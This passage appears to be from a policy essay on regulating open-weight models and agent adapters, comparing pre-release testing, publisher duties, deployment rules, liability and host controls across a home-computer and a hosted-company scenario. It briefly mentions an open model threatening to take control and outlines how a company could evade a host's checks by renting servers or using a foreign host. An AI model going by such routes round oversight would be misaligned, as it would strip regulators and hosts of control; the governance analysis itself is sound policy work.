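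A safety card for an agent adapter should also name the exact base version, the harness used in the tests and the model that wrote the training runs. The choice of that model affected how often Dixit's adapters leaked information. A repository could reject adapters without a complete card, but it would struggle to check whether the card was accurate. Publishers can also drop information when they upload a modified copy, and Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions on the original model often disappear this way.

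Controls that some people can evade may still reduce risk. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect their tiers only to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. That lag would give people time to prepare if an open model threatened to take control. Access controls could add to that time, but only if the files don't spread elsewhere first. Astral Codex Ten is more worried about people misusing open models, and a single copy may be enough for that.

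### A 27-billion-parameter model at home

Suppose an independent body has certified a 27-billion-parameter chat model as a tool. Months later, an anonymous publisher releases an adapter that turns it into a capable agent, and someone runs the model with the adapter on a home computer.

Pre-release testing is the only design that could have stopped this before the base model spread. If the assessors had tried a similar adapter, they could have refused the certificate, and the developer could have withheld the weights. A new test result does not affect a copy the user already has.

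Duties on the publisher would be hard to enforce because nobody knows who the publisher is. Even a known publisher might have no duties under the test that Williams and colleagues propose, because it applies only if the original model is regulated. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so regulation that started at 10²⁵ operations would not cover it.

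A deployment rule would make the user responsible, but the authorities would probably learn of the agent only after it had caused harm. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controlling the use of catastrophically dangerous models would require monitoring even small clusters of computers that could run them. It considers not training such models far less burdensome. Monitoring home computers would be harder still and would intrude on many more people. A repository could remove the adapter to slow its spread, but the user would still have the file.

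Liability could put more pressure on the base model's developer. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes joint and several liability for the most dangerous systems, so an injured person could claim the full amount from any responsible party. If the agent was powerful enough to qualify, the developer would be the obvious party to sue, since the publisher is unknown and the user may have little money. This would give developers a strong reason to test their models with adapters, but it could also lead them to stop publishing weights.

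### A company using a hosted trillion-parameter model

If a company uses a similar adapter with a trillion-parameter open-weight model on a host's servers, pre-release testing has the same strengths and weaknesses as before. The other designs work better in this case because the authorities can identify the companies involved.

A regulator could require the company to show test results before the agent handles real accounts. The host has the adapter file, so it can test the model and adapter together and switch the adapter off if it proves dangerous. If the company trained the adapter, it would also have the publisher's duties. If it used a file from an anonymous publisher, a deployment rule could still make it responsible for that choice. The threshold problem might remain, because Kimi K2's pre-training is also estimated to have used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

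The company could avoid the host's checks by renting servers and running its own software, or by using a host abroad. Both options cost money, and the company would still break the deployment rule if it operated in the country with that rule. A well-funded criminal group would care less about the expense or the rule. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because others lack the hardware and expertise.

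Hosts will have less influence if smaller models gain the abilities that now require a trillion parameters. More capable agents could then run on home computers, as BTL-3 Compact already can, and testing before release would be the main safeguard.
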